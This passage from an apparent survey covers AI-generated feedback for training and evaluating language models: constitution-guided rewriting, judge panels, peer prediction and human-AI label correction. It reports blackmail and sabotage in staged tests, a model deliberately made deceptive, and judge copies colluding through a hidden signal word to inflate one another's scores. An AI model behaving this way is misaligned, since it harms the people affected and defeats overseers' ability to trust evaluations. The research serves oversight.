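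Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) shows a model improving its own work by a different route. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from choosing blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in staged tests, which Claude Sonnet 4 did 22% of the time. They had Sonnet 4 write conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and draft the replies. It then reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. Models trained on the conversations misbehaved 19% of the time without that rewriting and about 1% of the time with it.

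This was training by imitation, like the first stage of Constitutional AI, so the model's judgement never became a reward. Kutasov and colleagues had less success in an earlier attempt that used AI judgement only to select examples. An AI evaluator filtered about 10,000 transcripts of staged dilemmas, keeping those in which the model had behaved well, but training on them lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF did worse still, probably because it judged such situations poorly. The comparison is rough because the two sets of training data covered different scenarios, but it suggests that a model can contribute more by explaining and rewriting than by choosing the better output.

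### Claude's constitution as a training tool

The constitution in that experiment was developed from the 16 principles. Anthropic published its current form in January 2026, replacing a list of standalone principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why. Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can train future versions on this data, so a current model helps judge outputs for its successors. The constitution is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both imitation and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell discuss in *Scaling Laws* (2026).

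The new form complicates the argument that written criteria are easy to inspect. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mostly favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules fail in unforeseen situations. It gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude were trained to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the user, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person.

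They also concede that rules have advantages: people can predict how a model will apply them and spot violations more easily. An evaluator may still misapply a one-sentence principle, but a reader can usually tell. Anyone can also read 20,000 words of considerations, but a verdict based on them is harder to check, because two careful readers could disagree about whether the evaluator got the answer right.

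Developers disclose much less about how they use such documents than about what is in them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes post-training that aims at the constitution's values. It also mentions workers on outside platforms who help through "preference selection", so people still compare outputs as part of the process. The card's account of training does not give the shares of labels or rewards that came from people and from models. Summaries by outsiders add little. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic disclosed training Claude Opus 5 partly on data from other models and fine-tuning it towards the constitution, but not much else about how it built the model.

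## The case for evaluation by peers

If a single AI evaluator misinterprets its criteria, the mistake affects every label until a developer notices it. Advocates of peer evaluation want models from different developers to assess one another's outputs, because when one model scores a bad output too highly, the others may not.

Some qualities also have no obvious authority to judge them. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) point out in *EigenBench* that what one person calls kind, another may call fawning. They let each model apply its own interpretation of kindness and then look for a consensus. Peer models can look for consensus by voting, ranking one another, or discussing a case before deciding. They can also be rewarded for answers that help predict other models' answers.

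### What a panel's votes are worth

In the simplest form of peer evaluation, several models judge an output separately and the majority verdict becomes the label. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges share every error, accuracy stays at 80%. If they act as a single judge on 39% of items and independently on the rest, the majority is right 85.9% of the time.

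In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation of judges with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

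Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 count as 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. More judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that human panels have about twice as many effective votes as the models.

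The best single judge also beat the panel, by 95.5% to 92.7%, at choosing the better of two answers, which is the task that produces preference labels. But a developer can't identify the best judge without a supply of correct answers, and voting is a reasonable hedge for a developer who lacks one. The nine judges in the sentence experiment averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge picked at random.

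A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

### Models make the same mistakes

Kohli's sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators. But models also share errors on questions with definite answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines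 AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Replacing a panel's members with better models may therefore make the panel less diverse.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

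An average correlation can also understate how often all the models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 480 questions and found 16, or 3.3%, that every model got wrong. A standard statistical model using the measured average correlation of 0.46 predicted only 0.11%. If a policy learned to produce outputs that all of those models misjudged, no vote among them would catch the error.

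Combining models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which three AI-written versions of a program voted on each result, cutting average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if the models were independent, and the choice of models mattered far more than the prompts.

### Ranking weighted by standing

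A simple vote counts the worst judge as much as the best. EigenBench gives more weight to models that their peers rate highly:

1. Two models answer the same prompt without knowing the criteria.
2. A third model, which doesn't know who wrote the answers, comments on each in light of a constitution, then picks the better one or declares a tie. It also sees the answers in the opposite order, and if it reverses its preference the result counts as a tie.
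3. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model converts these verdicts into shares of trust. Judge i's trust in model j, written T_ij, is the estimated probability that i would pick j's answer as the best of all.
4. Each model's score is the trust it receives from every judge, weighted by that judge's own score.

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

A computer can resolve the apparent circularity by starting with equal scores and repeating the calculation until they stop changing. Suppose models A and B each give 10% of their trust to C, while C gives itself 40%. A simple average gives C a score of 20%. The weighted score is only 14%, because C's low score reduces the weight of its rating of itself.

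To test the method, Chang and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to graduate-level science questions, without telling the judges which answers were correct. The resulting ranking was close to the models' true order of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It placed the four weakest models correctly but put the third-best eighth. The ranking was least reliable among the stronger models, and this matters because a reward needs to distinguish good outputs from slightly better ones.

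Chang and colleagues also compared models' judgments of which answers were kinder with those of seven people, including some of the study's authors. By their measure, models differed from people about as much as people differed from one another.

The weighting assumes that a model that meets the criteria is also good at judging whether other models meet them. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but less likely for plain speaking.

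### Discussion before the verdict

Judges could also exchange reasons before they vote, as human juries do. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The judges marked answers to questions in maths, science and general reasoning, and each could see the correct answer. Three judges first gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

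Discussion lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested, whether the three judges were different models or copies of the same one. Voting without discussion added only 0.06 points to the best judge's accuracy of about 89.5%.

According to *Debate or Vote* (2025), most of the large gains that earlier studies credited to discussion come from having several answers to vote on. Across seven benchmarks, a majority vote among copies of one small model raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% without any discussion.

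A vote after discussion can also overrule the model that was right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) had three different models debate questions from six benchmarks. When the models split, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. A small classifier was trained on records of the debates to decide when to overturn the majority, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct. A language model given the same job did more harm than good.

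Discussion did help in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), where two models exchanged feedback once on cultural questions. Accuracy rose in 19 of 21 settings, by an average of 7.05%. Perhaps the models could learn from each other because they knew different things about the cultures, whereas Laddha and colleagues' judges all had the correct answer already.

### Making honesty pay

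Voting and ranking work only if most judges report what they believe. Peer prediction, a method from economics, tries to give them a reason to. It pays people for reports that help predict other people's reports, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models:

1. Several models answer the same question.
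2. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability that model B would give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads model A's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. Model A's reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability. The models then swap roles until each has been scored against the others.

$$\text{reward to A} = \log P(\text{B's answer} \mid \text{A's answer}) - \log P(\text{B's answer})$$

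If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, A's reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If a misleading answer lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, A's reward is -0.69, and an empty answer that changes nothing earns 0. The expert never has to say which answer is better. If all the models start from the same background beliefs and the others are honest, A can't expect to gain by lying. If their background beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when the group is large and varied.

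This experiment, unlike those on voting and ranking, used the results to train a model. Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false or misleading answers. They then used peer prediction to rank answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive, and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of ranked answers. The training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. The expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better than ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

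Peer prediction often worked best with a weak expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert unable to solve the problem relies more on A's answer, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more and lowers A's score more. But performance varied widely with the choice of models. In one pairing, a 360-million-parameter expert scored an honest 3-billion-parameter model above its deceptive copy on 80% of questions. In another, with a 3-billion-parameter expert and a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance.

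The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Peer prediction is therefore least reliable in some of the subjects where developers most need it, since a program can check many mathematical answers but few essays.

### Dividing credit for a joint result

Developers increasingly train groups of agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in steps. When several agents produce one result, someone has to decide how much of the reward each has earned.

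The Shapley value, from game theory, credits each agent with the average amount it adds over every order in which the team could assemble. Suppose agent A alone produces work worth 40, B alone produces 20, and together they produce 100. A adds 40 if it joins first and 80 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 60. B adds 20 or 60, so its value is 40.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
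| A, then B | 40 | 60 |
| B, then A | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 40 |

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this division fair. Agents who contribute equally get equal credit, an agent who adds nothing gets nothing, and the shares sum to the total. But the exact calculation requires knowing what every possible team would achieve, and ten agents can form 1,023 teams. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore combines a Shapley-based estimate in each agent's reward with a shared reward for the team's accuracy and another for using tools well.

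The simplest alternative is to give every agent the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains why this works badly for large groups. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that directs a swarm of subagents, can take up to 1,500 coordinated steps on a task, and a single reward at the end provides little information about any one step. Kimi's developers avoid part of the problem by training only the main agent and leaving the subagents fixed.

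Other researchers use an AI evaluator to assign the credit. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026), a "coach" model scores every action from 0 to 10, taking into account the agent's role, the information it had at the time and what its tools returned.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a main agent that sends subagents to search the web and combines their reports into an answer. The system attempts each question four times, and each attempt gains or loses credit depending on whether its answer was better or worse than the average of the four. If one attempt succeeds, it receives about +1.73 and each failure receives about −0.58. A larger model outside the team then labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report in a failed attempt receives 0 instead of −0.58, and a harmful one in the successful attempt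 receives 0 instead of a share of the +1.73. Neutral reports keep the attempt's credit.

This raised accuracy on a test of difficult web searches to 73.49%, compared with 71.00% when all agents received the same credit. The model had scored 72.50% before either kind of training, so shared credit had made it slightly worse. But a single AI evaluator that could see the correct answer assigned the labels, so the subagents did not judge their teammates.

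### Collusion and leniency

Peers can also favour themselves or their allies, and weighting by standing can magnify the effect. Suppose model C in the earlier example gives itself 90% of its trust instead of 40%. Its score under a simple average rises from 20% to 37%, but its weighted score rises from 14% to 50%, because each increase in C's standing also increases the weight of its vote for itself. A group whose members trust only one another would benefit in the same way. *Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (2023), which tested the algorithm behind EigenBench on simulated online traders, found that attackers could keep high scores by rating their allies highly.

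EigenBench hides who wrote each answer, so colluding models would need a signal to recognize each other's answers. Chang and colleagues told up to five copies of a model to put the word "plebeian" in their answers and prefer any answer containing it. The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, but the relative scores of three ordinary models changed little. The copies didn't always follow the instruction, and Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt the copies would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

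Peer prediction has a similar weakness. In one test with four models, honest answers scored higher when one model was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. The method resisted deception better with a much weaker expert, but Qiu and colleagues' proofs do not cover collusion.

Judges can be lenient without colluding. Kim and colleagues found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and it also underrates stronger ones. But a high score for a related model isn't always favouritism. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than others on a five-point scale, and judges from OpenAI and Google rated them higher by similar margins, 0.39 and 0.35 points. This is evidence against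 special treatment by the Claude judge, though all three judges could share a bias.

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score one another's answers. As precautions, they hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and ignored the scores models gave themselves. On questions with known answers, peers' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for models' scores of their own answers. A model may still recognise its own style when names are hidden.

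Another safeguard is to give some of the weight to judges outside the group. Chang and colleagues describe a version of EigenBench that reserves a fixed share of the weight for people, to combine human and AI judgements. If people held 20% of the weight in the example and gave C 10% of their trust, C's inflated score would fall from 50% to 28%.

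## The case for joint assessment by people and AI

Advocates of joint assessment would divide the work according to what people and AI each do best. An AI evaluator can handle the many clear cases, and a few human verdicts can show where it goes wrong. Giving people a fixed share of the votes is the simplest way to combine human and AI judgement, but it ignores their different strengths.

Constitutional AI had a model judge harm and people judge helpfulness. A developer who divides the work by subject has to know in advance which subjects the model judges well. In newer designs, developers learn this from data. They can have the AI evaluator refer cases it is unsure about to people, measure its bias with a small human sample, or put annotators' reasons into its prompt. AI critics can also help people judge work that is hard to check. Merely pooling human and AI labels may achieve nothing.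 Lee, Phatale and colleagues saw no gain from doing so on summaries.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let an AI evaluator give a verdict only when its confidence clears a threshold. They set the threshold so that those verdicts will match the majority of human annotators at a rate the developer chooses. For a target of 90%, the procedure is:

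1. People label about 500 comparisons. The evaluator judges the same ones, with a confidence for each verdict.
2. Starting from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, the researchers count how often the evaluator disagrees with people among the verdicts that clear it.
3. From that count they calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, in case the sample was a lucky one.
4. They lower the threshold in steps, and stop before the bound passes 10%.

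Suppose 200 verdicts clear some threshold and 12 of them, or 6%, disagree with people. With 90% confidence the true rate is no more than about 8.8%, so the threshold can come down. At the next step 220 verdicts clear it and 18 disagree. That is only 8.2%, but the upper bound is now about 11%, so the threshold goes back to where it was. The resulting guarantee is

$$P(\text{evaluator agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

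where λ is the threshold and α the rate of disagreement the developer will tolerate. The guarantee can fail if the 500 comparisons were unrepresentative, but the developer also chooses how small that risk should be. Jung and colleagues set it at 10%.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but then few verdicts meet the threshold. Language models are overconfident judges. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced this gap to 9.5 points by running the evaluator five times, each time with a different set of human preferences as examples in the prompt, and averaging the probabilities, so that confidence falls when the runs disagree.

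On Reddit summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the system judged 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of comparisons but met the target in only 42% of trials. On chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. The system reached 80% by declining to judge about a fifth of the comparisons. It cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone because cheaper models handled most of the comparisons it did judge.

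In these experiments, difficult cases went to stronger models rather than to people. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged each case first, and cases where its confidence was too low went to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. A developer who wanted a label for every summary would have had to send people the 44% left without a verdict. Such cases are harder for people too. When Jung and colleagues collected several human verdicts for each chatbot comparison, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the system had declined, compared with 90.2% on those it had decided. A developer may therefore need several annotators for each case sent to people.

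The guarantee is also an average, so an evaluator could meet a 90% target while getting nearly every question of some rare type wrong. New cases must resemble the labelled ones, though the method still met its targets on outputs from models absent from the labelled sample. Later work offers guarantees of the same basic form. *SCOPE* (2026) bounds the error rate among the verdicts an evaluator keeps, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) cautions that its guarantee depends on stated assumptions and does not certify that any individual verdict is correct.

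A developer can also look for doubtful labels after the AI has judged everything. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair of answers and trained a reward model on the results. A reward model mostly learns the patterns that dominate its training labels, so if it scores the "rejected" answer above the "chosen" one, the label is probably wrong. People checked doubtful labels, but the method automatically reversed those that the reward model contradicted most strongly. The researchers then retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

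On two standard datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, this approach produced labels about as accurate as full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human work. Policies trained on the resulting data did better than policies trained on human labels alone, possibly because the human labels contain mistakes.

### Measuring the AI's bias and subtracting it

Sending uncertain cases to people doesn't help when an AI evaluator is biased but confident. If the evaluator scores too generously, people can estimate by how much by grading a small sample of the outputs themselves.

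Suppose an AI evaluator passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. On a further 200, chosen at random, it passes 72% and people pass 64%. The AI is too generous by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the notation of Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, it is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

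Here s̃ is the AI's score for an output, and s is the true score, which in this example comes from people. N is the number of outputs that only the AI judged, and n is the number that both people and the AI judged.

The corrected estimate has two advantages over the human figure of 64%. The AI passed a slightly higher share of the 200 outputs than of the 10,000, which suggests that the small sample happened to contain better outputs, and the correction allows for that. The corrected estimate is also more precise. If the AI passed 24 of the 200 outputs that people failed, and failed 8 that people passed, the human average would have a standard error of 3.4 points and the corrected estimate one of 2.8. Matching that precision with people alone would take about 290 verdicts. The best weighted average of the two estimates, about 63%, is as precise as almost 340 human verdicts. With the ideal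 weights, the combined estimate is never less precise than the human average.

The 8-point correction applies only to outputs like those in the sample. In this example, the AI passes 94% of the outputs that people pass, but fails only 67% of those that people fail. If the same AI evaluated a much better model, one that truly succeeds 90% of the time, it would pass 88% of that model's outputs, slightly below the true rate. Subtracting 8 points would give 80%, which is less accurate than no correction.

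Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this by working from the evaluator's two error rates:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

where p̂ is the share of outputs the AI passes, q₁ is how often it passes a good output and q₀ how often it fails a bad one. The formula gives 0.61 for the original model, close to the simpler correction, and recovers 90% for the better one. It assumes that the two error rates stay the same, which may not hold if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

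The formula can also add more noise than it removes. If the evaluator is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right at least 85% of the time before this method can give a better estimate than a plain average of the same number of human labels. At 90% accuracy, the method gives a better estimate for models whose true success rate is between 17% and 83%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

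### A preference loss with the bias removed

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to training. They start from direct preference optimization. Let ℓ be its loss on one pair of answers. The corrected loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left[\ell_j(\text{AI label})-\ell_j(\text{human label})\right]$$

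The first sum is the ordinary training loss on the AI's labels. The second covers the pairs that people have also labelled, and the bracket is zero where the two labels match. If they differ and the policy favours the AI's choice by a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 under the AI's label and 1.31 under the human one, so the bracket is −1. Subtracting it raises the loss and pushes the policy towards the answer people preferred. The weight w corrects for any difference between the models that wrote the two sets of answers.

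Xia and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The error from having only n human labels shrinks in proportion to √(1/n) with human labels alone, and to √(ν/n) with the correction, where ν is the share of pairs on which the AI and people disagree. If ν is 10%, 1,000 human labels with the correction add the same error to the bound as 10,000 without it. Because this is an upper bound that ignores constant factors, the actual saving may not be tenfold.

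In the main experiments the "AI" labels were simulated. The researchers took correct labels, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a poor evaluator, and restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs to represent human annotation. They also ran one test with real models, using a 1.7-billion-parameter language model as the weak evaluator and a 30-billion-parameter model in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

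| Win rate after training on | All labels pooled | Corrected loss | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, real weak evaluator | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The film reviews were compared with those of the starting model, and the summaries and the dialogue in the third row with reference answers. The correction closed about 90% of the gap between pooled and correct labels for summaries and for dialogue with random flips, but only 60% with the real evaluator. The 60% figure is probably the better guide, because a real evaluator's errors can all favour the same thing, such as longer answers, while random flips have no consistent bias.

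The comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the fifth of the pairs with restored labels, so it isn't clear how much the AI labels added. The results are good evidence that a developer with both kinds of label shouldn't treat them as equally reliable, but weaker evidence that the AI labels were useful.

A second method from the same work directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, so it does not need the Bradley-Terry model. On film reviews, it raised the win rate from 79.9% with pooled labels to 87.4%, compared with 96.4% with correct labels.

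### Keeping the annotators' reasons

A preference label omits the annotator's reasons. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) kept those reasons and gave them to the AI evaluator. They studied AI agents that read a user's emails, calendar and files, then send messages and make posts for the user. Such an agent may reveal a medical appointment to a colleague who only needed to know about a scheduling conflict. Whether this violates privacy depends on what people expect of one another, so the researchers argue that human judgement partly defines the violation.

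They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of responses. Annotators marked whether each response leaked something sensitive or left out something the task required, chose the better one, and explained their answers in writing. Training then worked as follows:

1. The policy writes four new responses to a scenario that people have annotated.
2. The evaluator compares them two at a time. Its prompt includes the two older responses and everything annotators wrote about them, with an instruction to treat this as guidance and not as the truth.
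3. It scores each comparison from −2 to +2, in both orders.
4. Each response's reward is its average score against the other three. A response that scores +2, +1 and 0 earns 1. Very short responses lose points, because an agent that writes almost nothing leaks almost nothing.

Two or more annotators read one pair of responses for each scenario. Their comments then help to judge however many new responses the policy produces, which people never see.

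Four frontier models agreed much more with one another when they could see the annotations, with average kappa on leaks rising from 0.47 to 0.71. This could be merely because they had all read the same comments, so a better test is to compare their verdicts with the researchers' own careful labels on 60 responses. Average kappa with those labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the models saw annotations only for the other response in the pair, which is closest to how the reward works. The annotators' majority verdict scored 0.62, so the gain brought the models about halfway to the human majority, though 60 responses is a small sample.

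To test whether this made a better reward, Tamber and colleagues trained three small models with three different rewards. The first checked for listed words and phrases that should or should not appear. The second came from a reward model trained on the human labels, and the third came from the evaluator with annotations in its prompt. The table gives the share of responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything.

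| Policy | Before training | Phrase matching | Trained reward model | Evaluator with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The evaluator was a frozen copy of the model being trained, so the model wasn't learning from a more capable one. Without the human annotations, the same evaluator was useless, and training on its verdicts made the model worse. This is strong evidence that the annotations supplied the judgement the evaluator lacked.

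The comparison with the trained reward model is less clear, because that model was trained on preferences and leak labels but not on the written reasons or the omission labels. Its policies omitted necessary information in 59% to 70% of responses, so its weaker results may come from the missing omission labels rather than the missing reasons. The judges that produced the final figures also had human annotations in their prompts, which might favour a policy trained the same way, although the trained models also improved on two outside benchmarks.

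The method needs people to annotate every training scenario. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) relaxed this requirement by using human labels to guide the labelling of similar cases. When their reward model got a human-labelled pair wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs that lacked reliable labels. When it got a pair right, they fetched fewer as its confidence rose, such as four at 55% and one at 90%. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with the most similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt.

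Eight rounds produced about a million labelled pairs. Annotators could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. The reward model from these rounds then helped to filter and relabel tens of millions more pairs without further human work, leaving a final set of 26 million. The best model trained on this set, with 8 billion parameters, outscored every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

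### How many human labels the AI can save

Correction makes each human label go further, but only up to a point. Dorner and colleagues proved that if r is the correlation between the AI's scores and the true ones, no unbiased method can make a human label do the work of more than

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

labels, however many outputs the AI judges. In the earlier example, where the AI and people disagreed on 32 of 200 outputs, r is about 0.65 and the limit is 1.7. The 200 human verdicts were already worth almost 340, and another million AI verdicts would bring them only to about 343. A correlation of 0.9 would raise the limit to 5.3.

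The limit is lower for the models developers most want to evaluate. If the AI's verdicts are right no more often than the model under evaluation succeeds, r² can't exceed one half, and the AI can at most halve the number of human labels needed. A developer who would have needed 1,000 labels still needs at least 500.

High agreement does not get round this. Consider a model that succeeds on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and three AI evaluators that each agree with people 90% of the time:

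| Failures caught, of 100 | Successes wrongly failed, of 900 | Most a human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.8 labels |
| 50 | 50 | 1.25 labels |
| 0 | 0 | 1 label |

The last evaluator passes everything, so its verdicts carry no information. The problem grows as models improve and failures become rarer.

Agreement is also a poor measure of bias. Evaluators with 90% agreement can overrate one model by up to 10 points and underrate another by up to 10. Without correction, their verdicts reliably rank two models only when the true scores differ by more than 20 points.

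Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. The largest possible saving was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2024, but the theorem applies equally to newer ones because it concerns the evaluator's accuracy relative to that of the model it judges.

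The proof assumes that true scores are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the aim is to estimate one model's average score. Letting the AI evaluator give probabilities helps somewhat, but the limit of two still holds for the standard correction if the evaluator is no more accurate than the model. The limit loosens if judging is easier than doing the task. An evaluator that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four. The theorem also applies to human evaluators. If expert verdicts are the truth, badly instructed crowdworkers face the same limit.

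Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same mathematics into a way to decide how many human labels to buy. If n* human labels would be enough on their own, and the AI judges N outputs, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{N}{1+\dfrac{N/n^*-1}{1-r^2}}$$

If r² is 0.7, a study that would need 200 human reviews without AI needs only 93 when the AI judges 400 outputs, and 65 when it judges 2,000. The number never falls below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60, so most of the reduction comes from the first 400 AI judgments. The developer has to estimate r² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few human reviews. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate.

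Kim also considers how to divide human reviews between different kinds of output. Suppose the AI judges 500 outputs of a kind it predicts well (r² of 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts poorly (0.3). The most efficient plan puts 33 human reviews on the first kind and 61 on the second. But concentrating on the difficult kind saves little compared with spreading reviews evenly, at most 12.9% in Kim's examples and barely 2% when the AI's reliability differs only moderately between the two kinds.

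### Why training can save more than measurement

Xu and colleagues' figure of 6% to 7% means that each human label took the place of about 15. The theorem's limit of two doesn't apply, because they chose which labels people should check instead of sampling at random, and they weren't estimating a model's average score.

Training can also succeed despite some errors that ruin a measurement. If an evaluator adds 8 points to every output's score, the average is wrong, but preference training uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the 8 points cancel. Random mistakes also matter less in training, which may be why Lee, Phatale and colleagues got equally good summarisers from human and AI labels.

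Conversely, if an evaluator slightly favours long answers, a few hundred human verdicts can correct its estimate of a model's average score. But if the same evaluator provides the reward during training, the policy learns to write longer answers, and correcting the average afterwards does not undo that.

A developer who trains a model with very few human labels still has to find out how good it is. If the model has become at least as accurate as its AI evaluator, Dorner and colleagues' limit applies in full, so a random check needs at least half as many human verdicts as it would without AI. People could therefore supply only a few per cent of the training labels while their verdicts still made up much of the cost of testing the model.

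## Whether human or AI judgements are more reliable

A check of an AI evaluator against human verdicts is only as reliable as those verdicts. "Reliable" here can mean consistent, giving the same verdict when shown the same outputs again, or valid, giving the right verdict. An evaluator that always prefers the longer answer is consistent, but it is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

Inconsistency limits validity. If an evaluator reverses itself on 20% of pairs, one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, so at most 90% of its verdicts can be right. Most studies report how much evaluators agree with one another. This doesn't directly measure consistency, because evaluators who disagree may each be consistent, or validity, because they may share a mistake.

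### Three psychiatrists with three standards

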